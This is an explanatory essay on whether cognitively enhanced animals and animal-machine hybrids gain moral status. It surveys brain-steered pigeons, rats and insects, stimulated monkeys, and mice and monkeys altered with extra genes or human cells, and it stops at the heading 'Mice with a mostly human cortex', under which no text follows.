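# The moral status of cognitively enhanced animals and animal-machine hybrids built for work

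## What is moral status, and which beings is the question about?

Morales (2026) reports in *Russian firm deploys brain-implanted pigeons as remote-controlled biodrones with cameras* that the Russian company Neiry sells aerial photographs taken by live pigeons, which carry a camera on the chest and are steered by electrical stimulation of the brain. According to Meduza's *Russian neurotechnology company says it can steer pigeon flocks* (2025), Neiry claims that the birds need no training after the implant surgery and that a pigeon itself "wants" to fly where its operators choose.

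People now alter animals for work or research through surgery, genetic changes and transplanted cells, and some of these alterations might raise an animal's mental abilities. Would that change what humans owe the animal? Most people think they owe a pigeon some care but that a good enough reason can justify killing it. Hardly anyone thinks the same about killing an adult human. Many philosophers explain this gap by the difference between the two minds, and if they are right, changing an animal's mind could change what humans may do to it. Others explain it by species, in which case making a pigeon cleverer would not change its moral status.

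The question appeared in fiction before most bioethicists took an interest. David Brin's novels, starting with *Sundiver* (1980), describe a future in which humans have raised chimpanzees and dolphins to speech and technology. Brin called this "uplift", a word that writers on animal enhancement later adopted. In his novels, an uplifted species owes a very long term of service to the species that raised it. *Crossing Species Boundaries* (2003), by the bioethicists Jason Scott Robert and Françoise Baylis, had more influence on the academic debate. It dealt with experiments that put human cells into animals. Robert and Baylis doubted that biology supplies any fixed boundaries between species, and suggested that part-human animals trouble people because nobody would know which obligations apply to them. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* (Clarke and Savulescu, 2021) adds cyborgs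 and lab-grown brain tissue to the list of puzzling beings.

### Mattering for one's own sake

A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, so that others owe it something directly. Someone who smashes the battery-powered drone that the pigeon competes against wrongs the drone's owner. Someone who tortures the pigeon may wrong an owner too, but on the usual view he also does something bad to the pigeon, even if nobody owns it. According to Clarke and Savulescu, harming a being with moral status is always bad in at least one respect, and anyone who defends the harm on balance has to count it. This allows a great deal of harm if the reasons are good enough, so a pigeon's moral status does not by itself show that operating on its brain is wrong.

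The philosopher David DeGrazia defines moral status more explicitly. He proposes that X has moral status when moral agents have obligations regarding X, X has interests, and the obligations rest at least partly on those interests. This seems to make the term redundant, since one could talk about obligations and interests instead. Some philosophers want to drop it. Benjamin Sachs argues that talk of moral status can obscure more than it explains, and Oscar Horta argues that it can distort our view of how to treat a particular individual in particular circumstances. DeGrazia keeps the term as convenient shorthand. Clarke and Savulescu give a better reason to keep it, which is that it links what people owe a being to nonmoral facts about the being, such as what it can feel or understand. Whether a change in an animal's brain changes what humans owe it is a question about that link.

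In *The Moral Status of Cognitively Enhanced Monkeys and Other Novel Beings*, Arnason defines moral status slightly more narrowly, as a claim to consideration that a being has because of its inherent characteristics. Some philosophers think that a being's relationships can give it moral status, and Arnason's definition excludes their view before the argument has begun. Defining moral status as mattering for one's own sake leaves the question open, as it should be at this stage.

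### Status and other kinds of moral value

Arnason's distinction between moral status and moral value is still useful. A random pebble on a beach has neither, and nobody does wrong by throwing it into the sea. The two Buddhas of Bamyan, statues carved into a mountain in Afghanistan, had moral value without moral status. They had no feelings or awareness, so it made no difference to them when the Taliban blew them up in March 2001, but Arnason thinks the act was wrong because the statues mattered to people.

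A being can have both moral status and value of other kinds. Arnason says a pet dog and a wolf living where wolves are plentiful may well have the same moral status, but the dog matters more because its bond with its owner gives it additional value. A stranger who kills the dog harms it and also wrongs its owner.

People easily attach this sort of value to engineered animals, so their reactions can be misread. A laboratory might guard a genetically altered monkey with unusual care because it is hard to replace. Arnason describes a 2018 cloning study that began with 129 monkey egg cells and ended with two live births. People who feel uneasy about throwing away a mouse with human cells in its brain may be showing respect for the human source of the cells, as they would with other human remains. Neither reaction shows that the animal has gained moral status. A rough check is whether the reason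 for protecting the animal would remain if nobody else cared about it, as the pain of an operation would and the difficulty of replacing the animal would not.

### Full moral status, sentience and persons

Full moral status is the strong protection usually given to adult humans, including protection against being killed or used in harmful research without consent. Arnason describes it as a set of basic rights, including rights to life, freedom and physical integrity. Laboratory animals have weaker protection, which Erler (2024) calls partial moral status in *Human Brain Organoid Transplantation*. Scientists accept a duty to look after the animals' welfare, but also accept causing them some discomfort, and sometimes killing them, when the research seems important enough.

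Clarke and Savulescu point out that there is no agreed ranking of animals' moral status like that of the British peerage, where an earl outranks a viscount and a viscount outranks a baron. Most people grant some moral status to monkeys and apes, many grant it to other mammals, and only some grant it to birds. So the pigeon's moral status is disputed even before it is enhanced. Clarke and Savulescu also think some being could have a higher status than an ordinary adult human, in which case "full moral status" is a misleading term.

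Clarke and Savulescu also point out that slave-owning societies assumed the enslaved had a lower moral status, and that Aristotle defended slavery by arguing that some humans lacked the capacity for deliberation and foresight and so needed masters. Clarke and Savulescu have no doubt that all ordinary adult humans are equal. But this history is a reason for some suspicion when the people who rank a being low profit from its work, as anyone who sells the services of an altered animal does.

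Most arguments about what moral status a being has appeal to a few mental capacities. Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. If a pigeon can feel pain, it is sentient, however simple the rest of its mental life. Self-consciousness is awareness of oneself as a subject that lasts through time. A self-conscious animal could look back on a past as its own, expect a future, and have plans that its death would cut short. An animal could in principle be sentient without being self-conscious, and many people think this is true of mice.

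Here "person" means a being of any species that is self-conscious and can reflect on its own thoughts. Arnason notes that this is close to John Locke's description of "a thinking intelligent Being, that has reason and reflection". Because the definition does not mention humans, it can include some nonhuman animals and exclude some humans. DeGrazia thinks that great apes may be "borderline persons", while the philosopher Michael Tooley has denied that human infants are persons. Many writers hold that all persons have full moral status and that everything else has less or none. Clarke and Savulescu are right that this view does not help much without further argument, because deciding who counts as a person is about as hard as deciding who has full moral status.

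### Five altered beings

Cognitive enhancement is an intervention that raises an individual's mental abilities above what they would otherwise have been, regardless of the species average. A dull rat that an implant made ordinary would therefore count as enhanced. Steering an animal does not by itself count as enhancement, because a bird that turns left when an operator sends a pulse has not become better at deciding where to go.

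Some of the relevant techniques join an animal to a machine. A brain-computer interface uses electrodes and electronics to read from a brain, stimulate it, or both. A cyborg animal is a living animal fitted with electronics that guide or extend what it does, such as Neiry's pigeons or the bees with brain controllers that The Week's *Russia’s ‘cyborg’ spy pigeons* credits to Chinese scientists. A biohybrid is any working system made of living tissue and engineered parts. Every cyborg animal is a biohybrid, but a biohybrid need not include a whole animal.

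Other techniques use no machinery. A neural chimera is an animal whose brain contains living cells from another species, usually human. These cells are often transplanted as a brain organoid, a small piece of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells. An organoid stops maturing fairly early in a dish. Erler explains that inside an animal it gets a blood supply and sensory signals, and can go on developing for many months longer. Mice, rats and monkeys have all received such transplants. Inserting a gene does not produce a chimera. A monkey with a human gene is still made entirely of monkey cells, though each may carry a short stretch of human DNA.

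Five cases, all of them real, cover most of this ground:

- The steered pigeon is a working bird that an operator directs through electrodes in its brain.
- The rat guided by a computer is a laboratory rat that finds its way through a maze with help from a program, which stimulates its brain.
- The monkey with a human gene is a rhesus monkey that carries the human version of MCPH1, a gene important in brain development.
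- The mouse with human brain tissue is a mouse into whose brain researchers have grafted a human brain organoid.
- The neurons on a chip are living nerve cells that grow on electrodes and exchange signals with a computer, with no animal around them.

Philosophers have tended to argue from Jeff McMahan's imagined "superchimp", a chimpanzee that acquires the mental abilities of a ten-year-old child. Clarke and Savulescu find it intuitive that such an animal should have the same full moral status as the child. None of the five cases is that simple. Surgery has changed the pigeon's life a good deal but may have left its intelligence unchanged. The neurons on a chip are an even odder case, because no ordinary animal's abilities could serve as the baseline, and it is unclear whether there is a subject there at all.

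### Enhancement that changes status and enhancement that changes needs

According to Erler, some enhancements would take an animal past a threshold and substantially change its moral status. His example is an animal that gains self-awareness, or a theory of mind (the ability to attribute thoughts to others), after a transplant. Other enhancements leave an animal's moral status unchanged but still matter ethically because they change what the animal needs or how well its life goes. For example, ordinary laboratory noise might distress an animal whose hearing has improved, and its keepers would then have to take special measures to protect it.

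The hearing example shows that what humans owe an animal can change without any change in its moral status, because the same concern for its welfare requires different treatment once the animal is different. These obligations can change even without enhancement. A pigeon with electrodes in its brain faces a surgical risk that other pigeons don't, and the people who operated on it are responsible for that risk. (According to Meduza, Neiry told reporters that it aims for every bird to survive the procedure, but gave no current survival figures.) The harder dispute is whether there is a threshold, or at least a fairly narrow zone, in which a being's moral status changes, as Erler's division requires. Some philosophers reject a sharp line between the partial status of animals and the full status of humans. If they are right, many small improvements could each add a little to what an animal is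 due, with no single one being decisive.

Much of the public worry about these animals is that they are becoming human. Erler takes up the bioethicist Insoo Hyun's distinction between biological humanization, in which an animal acquires some human-like feature, and moral humanization, in which the feature raises the animal's moral standing. Even moral humanization is not the same as enhancement. Somebody might believe that a chimera with a human-looking face deserves higher status because of its face, without claiming that the animal could do anything new. Erler does not find this view persuasive, but it is intelligible.

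An animal can also be enhanced without gaining moral standing. Erler's example is an animal that reacts faster after a transplant but acquires no higher mental capacity. The MCPH1 monkeys are a similar case. Their makers reported shorter reaction times, better short-term memory and a more human-like pattern of brain development. The title of their paper emphasized the brain development, but the memory result is more relevant to what humans owe the monkeys, and it would be just as relevant if the gene had come from a baboon.

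An enhancement could even make an animal less like a human. Erler imagines an animal whose working memory rises beyond the human range, and he cites evidence that young chimpanzees already beat human adults at certain memory tasks. He also rejects the idea that only "uniquely human" traits can matter morally. If being a person is important, he argues, it would be absurd for it to lose its importance once somebody discovered a nonhuman person. For this reason he agrees with Chen and colleagues, who study the ethics of such transplants, that asking whether a transplant has enhanced an animal is more useful than asking whether it has humanized it. They argue in part that the animal's welfare needs attention even if its abilities never come near those of a human.

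## Have brain implants made working animals smarter?

Companies now offer animals with brain implants for work. These implants steer an animal or change its appetite, and nobody has shown that any of them improves an animal's thinking. A few laboratory experiments have come closer, with rats and monkeys doing better on a mental task while the equipment was running, but the equipment may have prompted the animals without improving their thinking.

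### How steering works

Steering a rat takes a signal for direction and a signal for reward. The direction signal is a current in the part of the cortex that handles sensation from the whiskers, which rats use to feel their way. It can make a rat feel as if something has brushed one side of its face. The reward signal is a pulse to the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of nerve fibers in the brain's reward system. It raises dopamine levels, and a rat will work for such pulses much as it will work for water.

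Neither signal moves the rat's legs. The rat has to learn what the false touch means, much as a dog learns to sit. If it turns to the correct side after the touch, it gets a pulse of reward, and after enough repetitions it turns on cue. The reward pulse can also become a signal to keep moving forward.

Talwar, Xu, Hawley and colleagues (2002), in *Rat navigation guided by remote control*, used brain electrodes to guide rats from as far as 500 meters away. As a rat approached a turning in a maze, the researchers made it feel a false touch on one side and rewarded it for turning that way. They fitted five rats with electrodes and backpacks of electronics, according to Science News' *Rescue Rat*, and the US military's research agency, DARPA, paid for the work. Talwar said that the 2001 earthquake in Bhuj, India, and the September 11 attacks had given the team the idea of sending rats into collapsed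 buildings.

Scientific American's *Researchers Guide Rats by Remote Control* reports that the operators could guide the rats outside the maze too, in open surroundings, and took them through piles of broken concrete. They also got the rats to explore brightly lit open arenas, which rats instinctively avoid.

It would be odd to call this an improvement in the rat's mind. Rats have good reason to avoid bright open places, where predators can see them, and the steered rats went in anyway. They did keep some caution. According to Innovations Report, even continuous reward stimulation could not make a rat jump from a dangerous height. "They're not zombies, they work with their instincts," Talwar said. But the operator chose the route, for a purpose that was not the rat's.

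The idea was already old by then. In 1963 the neurophysiologist José Delgado stopped a bull by remote control, using electrodes in its brain, and during the Cold War the CIA tried to control six dogs in a similar way. T-invariant's *Doves of the “Russkiy Mir”* (2026), an investigation of Neiry by an outlet that covers Russian science, argues that animal control has not advanced much beyond Delgado's bull. It adds that nobody ever put remote-controlled rats to practical use.

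### Pigeons for hire

Neiry's pigeons have come closer to a real job than the rats did. The company first tested them on November 25, 2025, on a flight from the laboratory and back, and exactly a year later it announced that it was taking orders for aerial photography. Karpova (2026), in *Russia's Neiry Has Begun Selling Aerial Photography by “Biodrone” Pigeons*, gives figures from the company's press office. In a year of tests the pigeons made more than 100 flights outside the laboratory. The longest lasted more than 10 hours, with the operator 100 kilometers away. Prices start at 300,000 rubles per square kilometer, which Neiry says is comparable to ordinary drones, and the company promises to charge less for regular flights along one route. The camera's images have a resolution finer than 20 centimeters per pixel.

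The birds can fly under an operator's control or along a preset route, according to Vedomosti's *Biodrone Pigeons Have Made More Than 100 Flights Outside the Laboratory* (2026). Jones (2026) adds in *Spy pigeons?* that the system is still being tested and is available only in Russia.

All these figures come from the seller. When T-invariant looked into Neiry in February 2026, the company had published no scientific paper explaining in detail how its implants work. Its test video showed birds turning left and right on command, but their flight looked nothing like natural movement. Steering birds with implants is plausible, because Chinese researchers had already published results showing that they could make pigeons take off, hover, turn and fly forward on command. Neiry mainly claims greater distance and endurance, which outsiders have had little chance to check.

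The commands Karpova lists are to take off, turn and land. The pigeon does everything else, including beating its wings, keeping its balance and coping with the wind. It gets its energy from food, which is why Neiry can advertise a drone that never needs recharging. The electronics take over the choice of route, which is strange because people have kept pigeons for centuries for their skill at finding the way home.

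It is less clear how Neiry's pulses make a pigeon turn. In Talwar's method the rat has to learn what the false touch means, whereas Neiry says its birds need no training, according to Meduza. Government Technology's *What birds is this Russian startup using to create biological drones?* describes "mild stimulation" that prompts a pigeon to take a certain path but otherwise leaves it to behave naturally. If both accounts are right, the pulses presumably act on an urge the pigeon already has rather than on a learned cue. Neiry's founder, Alexander Panov, has compared the birds' loss of freedom to that of a horse under a rider. Whatever its merits as an ethical defense, the comparison is fair with regard to intelligence, because having a rider does not make a horse smarter.

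### Cows and cockroaches

The Russian technology site www1.ru (2025) reported that a Neiry subsidiary, NeuroHorns, had also put electrodes into the brains of five dairy cows, in operations that took about 30 minutes each. The cows stayed conscious, and all survived. The electrodes reach areas involved in appetite, stress and reproduction, and the system adjusts the stimulation automatically, for example to restore a cow's appetite when it drops. The company says preliminary data show a steady rise in milk yield, but the report gives no figure. Sentient's *Neurotech Company Says Its Brain Chips Could Make Cows Produce More Milk* notes that nobody has independently verified the effects.

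Even if the company is right about the milk, a cow that eats more and gives more milk has changed in motivation and bodily output, not in mental ability. The implant could still matter a great deal to the cow. Adam Shriver, an ethicist who works on agriculture, told Sentient that the stimulation might feel like control by an outside force, which would presumably be stressful, or that the cow might be tricked into thinking it was making the decision itself. The second possibility sounds close to what Neiry means when it says that a pigeon "wants" to turn.

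Cyborg cockroaches are further from the market, though more of the evidence about them is public. Their makers want to use them to search rubble after disasters, and try to leave as much control as possible to the insect. *Burst Stimulation for Sustained Locomotion Control and Autonomous Navigation*, a 2026 study of cyborg beetles, states the usual principle that the device handles high-level control, such as direction, and the insect's nervous system handles the walking. Osaka University's *Combining millions of years of evolution with tech wizardry* (2025) describes a similar system for cockroaches, in which sensors detect motion and obstacles and the circuit sends a navigation command only when one is needed. Otherwise the cockroach climbs, follows walls and rights itself after a fall as it normally would. The cockroaches reached the target on unfamiliar sandy courses strewn with stones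 and wood, though not every time. *Construction, Control, and Application of Cyborg Animal* (2026), a review of the field, gives a best completion rate of about 69% for the navigation algorithms of Mochammad Ariyanto, the Osaka study's lead author, and his colleagues.

Australian researchers have extended this work from finding people to treating them. In *Paraborg*, Le, Phan and colleagues (2026) fitted giant burrowing cockroaches, which grow to about 8 centimeters, with either a camera or a small automatic injector. According to The Medical Republic's *Cyborg bugs can go where no doctor fits*, the team used five insects, each with electrodes at both antennae. People steered the cockroaches and supervised the injections. The University of Queensland's *Paramedic cockroaches* reports a 95% success rate when the insect started within 15 centimeters of the target, and 72% when it had to navigate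 there first. The researchers hope rescue teams of these insects will work in real emergencies within five to ten years.

Other recent work shows how much a cyborg insect's performance can improve without any change in its mind. *Fully Implanted Miniature Radio Controller Boosts Cyborg Insect Mobility in Challenging Terrains*, another 2026 study, compared cockroaches that carried their electronics in a backpack with cockroaches that had the electronics inside the body. Nineteen of 20 cockroaches with implants crossed a stretch of bricks, against 40% of those with backpacks, and 12 of them got through a slit that none of four backpack carriers could pass. The cockroaches with implants had simply stopped getting stuck. In *Underwater Suit-Wearing Cyborg Insect Capable of Hours-Long Diving and Terra-Aqua Travel* (2026), researchers gave cockroaches a diving suit, which lets them work underwater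 for hours. A human diver gains the same sort of ability from an air tank, and nobody thinks the tank makes the diver cleverer. (Whether cockroaches can feel anything is a separate and disputed question.)

### Rats with a computer's help

Yu, Pan and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligence-Augmented Rat Cyborgs in Maze Solving*, tried to improve a mental ability in rats, solving mazes. At Zhejiang University in China, they built a wooden maze of 100 squares with movable walls and put water and a box of peanut butter in the far corner. Six rats, already trained to turn on cue, solved 14 different layouts once each on their own, and later solved the same layouts with help from a computer.

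The computer started without a map of the maze. A camera above the maze tracked the rat, and the program mapped the squares the rat had explored. The program indicated a left or right turn when the rat was about to enter a passage that could not lead to the goal, when it was going in circles, and when the program had calculated that only one route could be right. A person watching the screen then sent that signal to the rat. The rest of the time the rat went where it liked. Yu and colleagues argue that the person sending the signals added no intelligence, since the program had found every path.

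They also ran a maze-solving program on the same layouts without a rat. Their figures, averaged over the six rats, are below.

| | Rats alone | Same rats with computer | Computer alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps to reach the goal | 115.7 | 71.2 | 77.8 |
| Different squares visited | 59.7 | 52.3 | 60.5 |
| Time, relative to rats alone | 100% | 55% | – |

Of the six rats, five improved by a statistically significant amount on steps, four on squares visited and four on time. But with the computer's help, all six visited significantly fewer squares than the computer did alone, so the rats were contributing something. Smell may partly explain this, since the computer could not smell the peanut butter.

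The rats always ran each maze alone before running it with help, so they might have done better the second time because they remembered it. Yu and colleagues tried to prevent this by waiting at least four days between the two runs, giving the rats other mazes in the meantime, washing the maze and swapping its physical walls. They also ran two experiments to test for memory. In one, they reversed the order, so that two rats solved five new mazes with help and then the same five alone. Both rats took more steps alone in every maze. In the other, they flipped the layout of each maze before the assisted run, which made memory nearly useless, and the assisted runs still took fewer steps. These checks make memory an unlikely explanation, although the two rats tested were the ones that had saved the most steps in the main experiment.

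In the reversed experiment, the rats had already been through those five mazes by an efficient route, but they went back to wandering when the help stopped. They may have kept a small benefit, since there was no comparison group of rats that faced those mazes for the first time without help. The large gain, though, lasted only while the rats received signals. Yu and colleagues word their claim fairly carefully. They say that the rat's maze-solving has been augmented "from the systematic perspective", meaning that the rat and computer together do better. Whether the computer's skill is also the rat's depends on whether the computer counts as part of the animal.

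In *Maze learning by a hybrid brain-computer system* by Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2016), rats wired to a computer that applied rules learned a maze better than ordinary rats did, even when the researchers had blocked their sight and whisker sensation. Without those two senses, the rats probably got much of their useful information through the electrodes. The review *Construction, Control, and Application of Cyborg Animal* describes a comparison in which rats that used their own abilities with occasional correction from a computer did better than both free rats and rats under full control.

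Neiry's rat Pythia is the extreme case. According to www1.ru's *Experiment “Pythia”* (2024), the rat answers questions on physics, history and neurophysiology by using a keyboard. Somebody asks a question aloud, an AI system works out the answer, and the implant gives the rat one bodily sensation for "yes" and another for "no". The report calls Pythia the world's first smart rat, but the rat has learned only which response goes with which sensation, so if the AI got the physics wrong, the rat would too. T-invariant reports that Vasily Popkov, a Moscow State University biologist who took part, has called Pythia a testbed for refining the technology.

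### A stimulator in the monkey's prefrontal cortex

The monkeys that Robert Hampson and colleagues studied in 2012 are a better candidate for real enhancement, because no outside source gave them the answer. They were rhesus macaques trained on a delayed-match-to-sample task, in which a monkey sees an image, waits while it is hidden, and then has to pick it out of a set. Doing this well takes memory and a sound decision.

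The researchers worked in the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that is important for decisions. *Closing the loop in primate prefrontal cortex* (Opris, Fuqua and colleagues, 2012), a companion study by members of the same team, traced how neurons in different layers of this region interact while a monkey does the task. Signals pass from the upper layers to a deeper one, layer 5. Hampson's team recorded from both and built a mathematical model that linked firing in the upper layers to firing in layer 5. The model drew on the patterns that accompanied successful performance, according to *Inter-laminar microcircuits across neocortex*. When the monkey was about to choose, the device converted activity in the upper layers into a matching pattern of pulses and delivered the pulses to layer 5.

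According to *What Is the Evidence for Inter-laminar Integration in a Prefrontal Cortical Minicolumn?*, the monkeys performed significantly better with the stimulation than they normally did without it. Hampson and colleagues also disrupted the monkeys' decisions with a drug, and the same kind of stimulation restored their performance.

In the maze experiments, the computer worked out something the rat had not and passed it on as a turn signal. In the monkey experiments, the pulses imitated what the monkey's own neurons did on good trials, so the device seems to have strengthened a process already taking place in the monkey's brain. That is much closer to what people ordinarily mean by making an animal smarter. But the result is narrow, because the monkeys got better at a task they already knew while a stimulator was running, and getting better at matching images does not give a monkey a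 new kind of thought.

The same line of research later moved to the hippocampus, a part of the brain essential for memory. *Distributed encoding of spatial and object categories in primate hippocampal microcircuits* (2015) reported that model-based stimulation enhanced monkeys' encoding of where things were and what they were. *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (2024), by Roeder, She, Hampson and colleagues, extended the work to people. This research aims to treat patients, whereas the pigeon and insect projects of 2025 and 2026 aim to make animals easier to direct and better at getting through difficult places.

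### Steering, restoring and raising

Talwar's rats, Neiry's pigeons and the rescue cockroaches go where people steer them, using abilities the animals had before the operation. Pythia belongs in the same group, despite the physics questions. The cows differ slightly because nobody directs their movements, but their implants also work by changing what an animal is inclined to do.

Hampson's drugged monkeys count as enhanced, as would a dull rat made ordinary by an implant, but their implants only restored abilities they had before they were drugged. It is hard to see how this could raise their moral status. Anyone who thinks that status depends on mental abilities would presumably say the monkeys were owed the same protection all along.

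That leaves implants that raise an ability above the animal's own normal level, and very few cases qualify. The monkeys in Hampson's undrugged condition do. So do the monkeys with hippocampal stimulation, according to the researchers. The maze rats qualify only if the computer counts as part of the rat. None of these animals works outside a laboratory.

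## Have added genes or human cells made animals smarter?

The electrodes in Hampson's monkeys helped only while the stimulator was running. A gene added to an embryo stays for life, and human cells that settle in a newborn animal's brain can too, so these methods come closer to giving an animal a different mind. Extra genes have made mice, rats and monkeys somewhat better at remembering things, and human support cells seem to have done the same for mice. Human neurons have so far, at best, restored part of the ability that researchers had first taken away. Scientists made all these animals to study memory, evolution or disease, and nobody has put one to work.

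### What the tests measure

Almost every claim that an altered animal is smarter rests on a few laboratory tests.

| Test | What the animal does | What counts as better |
|---|---|---|
| Morris water maze | Swims in a pool until it finds a platform just under the surface, using landmarks in the room | Reaching the platform sooner |
| Contextual fear conditioning | Gets foot shocks in a chamber and returns to the chamber later | Freezing for longer on its return |
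| Trace conditioning | Learns that one signal predicts an event that follows after a gap | Reacting to the signal |
| Delayed matching or non-matching | Sees or visits one thing, waits, then has to pick the same thing (or the other one) | More correct choices |
| Object recognition | Explores some objects, and later meets a familiar one beside a new one | Spending more time on the new one |
| Y maze | Explores a maze with three arms | Going to the arm it has not just seen |

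These are mostly memory tests, and researchers can easily misread them. A mouse that swims faster will reach the platform sooner even if its memory is no better. A mouse that freezes for longer may remember the chamber well, or it may have felt the shock more sharply or be generally nervous. Careful experimenters therefore use several tests and compare each altered animal with unaltered littermates.

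### Extra NR2B in mice and rats

The best-known "smart" mice date from 1999. Joe Tsien, Min Zhuo, Guosong Liu and their colleagues altered the NMDA receptor, a protein on neurons that lets calcium in when a neighboring neuron releases the chemical glutamate while the receiving neuron is already electrically active. The calcium sets off changes that strengthen the connection between the two cells, and many neuroscientists think the brain stores memories partly in this way. One component of the receptor, NR2B, lets calcium in for longer, and animals produce less of it as they grow up. Tsien's team made mice that produced extra NR2B in the forebrain throughout life.

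*Genes and signaling pathways involved in memory enhancement in mutant mice* (Lee, 2014) reviews experiments on the genetically altered mice. They did better than their unaltered littermates in the water maze and had stronger fear memories, both of the chamber where they had been shocked and of a cue that had come with the shock. They also lost their fear faster once the shocks stopped, so they were not simply more fearful. Later experiments found the same advantage in old mice, and better working memory in a T-shaped maze.

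In the first experiments, the altered mice still recognized objects after one and three days, when ordinary mice had begun to forget, but after a week the two groups were about equal. Tsien's team nonetheless concluded that genetic enhancement of intelligence and memory in mammals was feasible, though they had good evidence about memory and much less about intelligence.

Other experiments supported the memory result. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2009) found that rats given extra NR2B did better on tests of object recognition, the water maze and delayed non-matching (*Genetic Enhancement of Memory and Long-Term Potentiation but Not CA1 Long-Term Depression*). Cui, Jin and colleagues (2011) found that mice with extra NR2B in the forebrain had better working memory, including on a task that required tracking a growing set of smells (*Forebrain NR2B Overexpression Facilitating the Prefrontal Cortex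 Long-Term Potentiation*). Tsien was an author of both papers, so neither is an independent check.

The 1999 experiments used only male mice. Other researchers later ran a more independent test with both sexes. Altered males tended to learn the water maze faster than ordinary males, but altered females tended to learn it more slowly than ordinary females. The altered mice did no better than ordinary mice at object recognition. So the gain is probably real but depends on the animal's sex and on the task.

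The extra NR2B also had a drawback. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2001), in *Genetic enhancement of inflammatory pain by forebrain NR2B overexpression*, found that the altered mice reacted like ordinary mice to brief pain but more strongly to injury and inflammation. Two of the areas with extra NR2B, the anterior cingulate cortex and the insula, are involved in pain. The spinal cord had no extra NR2B, so the difference presumably arose in the brain. When the researchers injected formalin, an irritant, under the skin, the altered mice licked the spot more than ordinary mice did. *Plasticity of NMDA receptor NR2B subunit in memory and chronic pain* reports similar increases in a second line of altered mice, so the first result is unlikely to be a fluke.

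The stronger fear memories probably do not come from a more painful shock, because foot shocks are brief and, as far as the tests could show, both groups felt brief pain about equally. The pain finding also matters for the animals' care, since the usual pain relief after an operation might be too little for mice with extra NR2B. Extra NR2B is a clear real example of the kind of enhancement Erler describes, which changes an animal's needs without changing its moral status.

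NR2B is one of many genes that scientists have altered to improve memory in mice, and Lee's review lists 47 kinds of mutant mouse with better memory. Scientists produced many of them by deleting a gene, which is surprising because deleting or altering a gene in the brain usually makes memory worse. Some of the gains are narrow. Mice without the gene *Gcn2* learned the water maze better than ordinary mice when their training was light, but they did worse at contextual fear conditioning, which tests whether they remember where they were hurt. Mice with extra EC-SOD, an enzyme, had the same mixture of gain and loss. It is hard to call either kind of mouse smarter overall. Mice without the gene *Kvβ1.1* improved in the water maze only when they were old.

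### Human genes in monkeys and mice

Most of these mice had either more or less of something that mice already have. In 2019, Lei Shi, Bing Su and colleagues at the Kunming Institute of Zoology in China went further and put a human gene into monkeys. Mutations in this gene, MCPH1, can leave people with an abnormally small brain, and the team wanted to know whether the human version helps explain why human brains develop as they do. They used a virus to carry the gene into rhesus monkey embryos. This produced eleven monkeys with the human gene, five of which survived to take part in the tests.

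The transgenic monkeys had better short-term memory and quicker reactions on a delayed-matching task like the one Hampson's monkeys did. Their brains matured more slowly, as human brains do, but grew no larger than usual.

Five monkeys is a small sample for a claim about intelligence. Monkeys differ a good deal in how quickly they learn and how willing they are to work at a screen, so one or two quick animals could shift the average. The cause of the improvement is also unclear, because the team compared monkeys that had the human gene in addition to their own with unaltered monkeys. A third group with extra copies of the monkey gene would have shown whether the human sequence mattered or just the additional gene. The study is good evidence that a human gene can change how a monkey's brain develops, but only suggestive evidence that the gene makes monkeys smarter.

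Since then, work on genes that only humans have has mostly used mice, with particular attention to two genes, ARHGAP11B and SRGAP2C. In 2020 Michael Heide, Wieland Huttner and colleagues put ARHGAP11B into marmosets, which are small monkeys, and found that it enlarged the fetal cortex and made it fold. They ended the pregnancies before birth, partly because they could not predict how the gene would affect a living marmoset's mind, so there was no behavior to test. In 2021 Huttner's laboratory reported that adult mice with the gene had a larger cortex, adapted more flexibly when what they had learned no longer applied, and were less anxious. That year Ewoud Schmidt, Franck Polleux and colleagues reported that mice with SRGAP2C had more connections between areas of the cortex and were better at learning to tell sensations apart.

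These gains are roughly the same in size and kind as the NR2B gains. The human origin of ARHGAP11B makes the result more newsworthy, but mice with the gene still do the same tasks as other mice, somewhat better.

### Human glial cells in mice

In 2013, Xiaoning Han, Maiken Nedergaard, Steven Goldman and colleagues at the University of Rochester reported the clearest result from transplanted human cells. They injected human glial progenitors, which develop into the brain cells that support neurons, into newborn mice whose immune systems could not reject them. Many of the cells became astrocytes, star-shaped glia that are much larger and more intricate in humans than in mice. The human astrocytes kept their human size and passed calcium signals about three times as fast as the mice's own astrocytes.

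As adults, the mice did better than ordinary mice at learning a maze, remembering where objects had been, and two kinds of fear conditioning. Connections between their neurons also strengthened more readily. Han's team then ran the control that Shi's study lacked, giving other mice glial progenitors from mice by the same procedure, and saw no improvement. The gain therefore came from something about human glia, not from the surgery or the mere presence of additional cells.

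In 2014 members of the same group reported that the human progenitors multiply and gradually displace most of the mouse's own, leaving the animal with mouse neurons and largely human glial progenitors. This is awkward for anyone who expects human neurons to be what matters, because the best evidence that human cells can raise an animal's abilities above normal comes from glial cells, which most people would not associate with thinking.

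### Human neurons in rats

Researchers have had less success in making animals smarter with human neurons, though they have rarely tried to. *Brain Organoid Transplantation* (Shen and Kokaia, 2025) reviewed 24 studies that put human brain organoids into living brains. Much of this work aims to repair damage from stroke or injury, or to model disease. In two studies, for example, grafts of midbrain tissue or cells restored some of the movement that mice had lost to a version of Parkinson's disease. The group that first reported transplanting a human brain organoid into mice, in 2018, tested the animals in a maze and found no lasting advantage.

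The most thorough work on healthy animals comes from Sergiu Pașca's laboratory at Stanford. Revah, Gore and colleagues (2022), in *Maturation and circuit integration of transplanted human cortical organoids*, transplanted human cortical tissue into the part of newborn rats' cortex that deals with touch. They chose newborns because a pup's circuits are not yet complete, so the human neurons could still receive long-range connections from a region that handles incoming sensation, as Quanta Magazine's *Lab-Grown Human Cells Form Working Circuits in Rat Brains* (2022) explains. The tissue grew to fill about a third of one hemisphere, and some of the human neurons responded when the researchers moved the rat's whiskers.

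Revah's team then tested whether the human cells could affect a rat's behavior. They had altered the human neurons to fire in response to blue light. Thirsty rats got water if they licked a spout while the blue light was on, but not if they licked under light of another color. After about two weeks of training, the rats licked more when the human neurons were active.

This was an impressive demonstration that the two kinds of tissue had joined up, but it has a lot in common with Talwar's steered rats. The rat felt in some way that something had happened in its brain and learned that this meant water. An electrode could have given it the same kind of cue. The team also found no seizures and no problems with memory or movement. It matters more for the rats' moral status that the human tissue did not make them noticeably better at anything. The tissue also lacked the normal layers of a cortex,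 so it was far from being a piece of working human brain.

### Mice with a mostly human cortex

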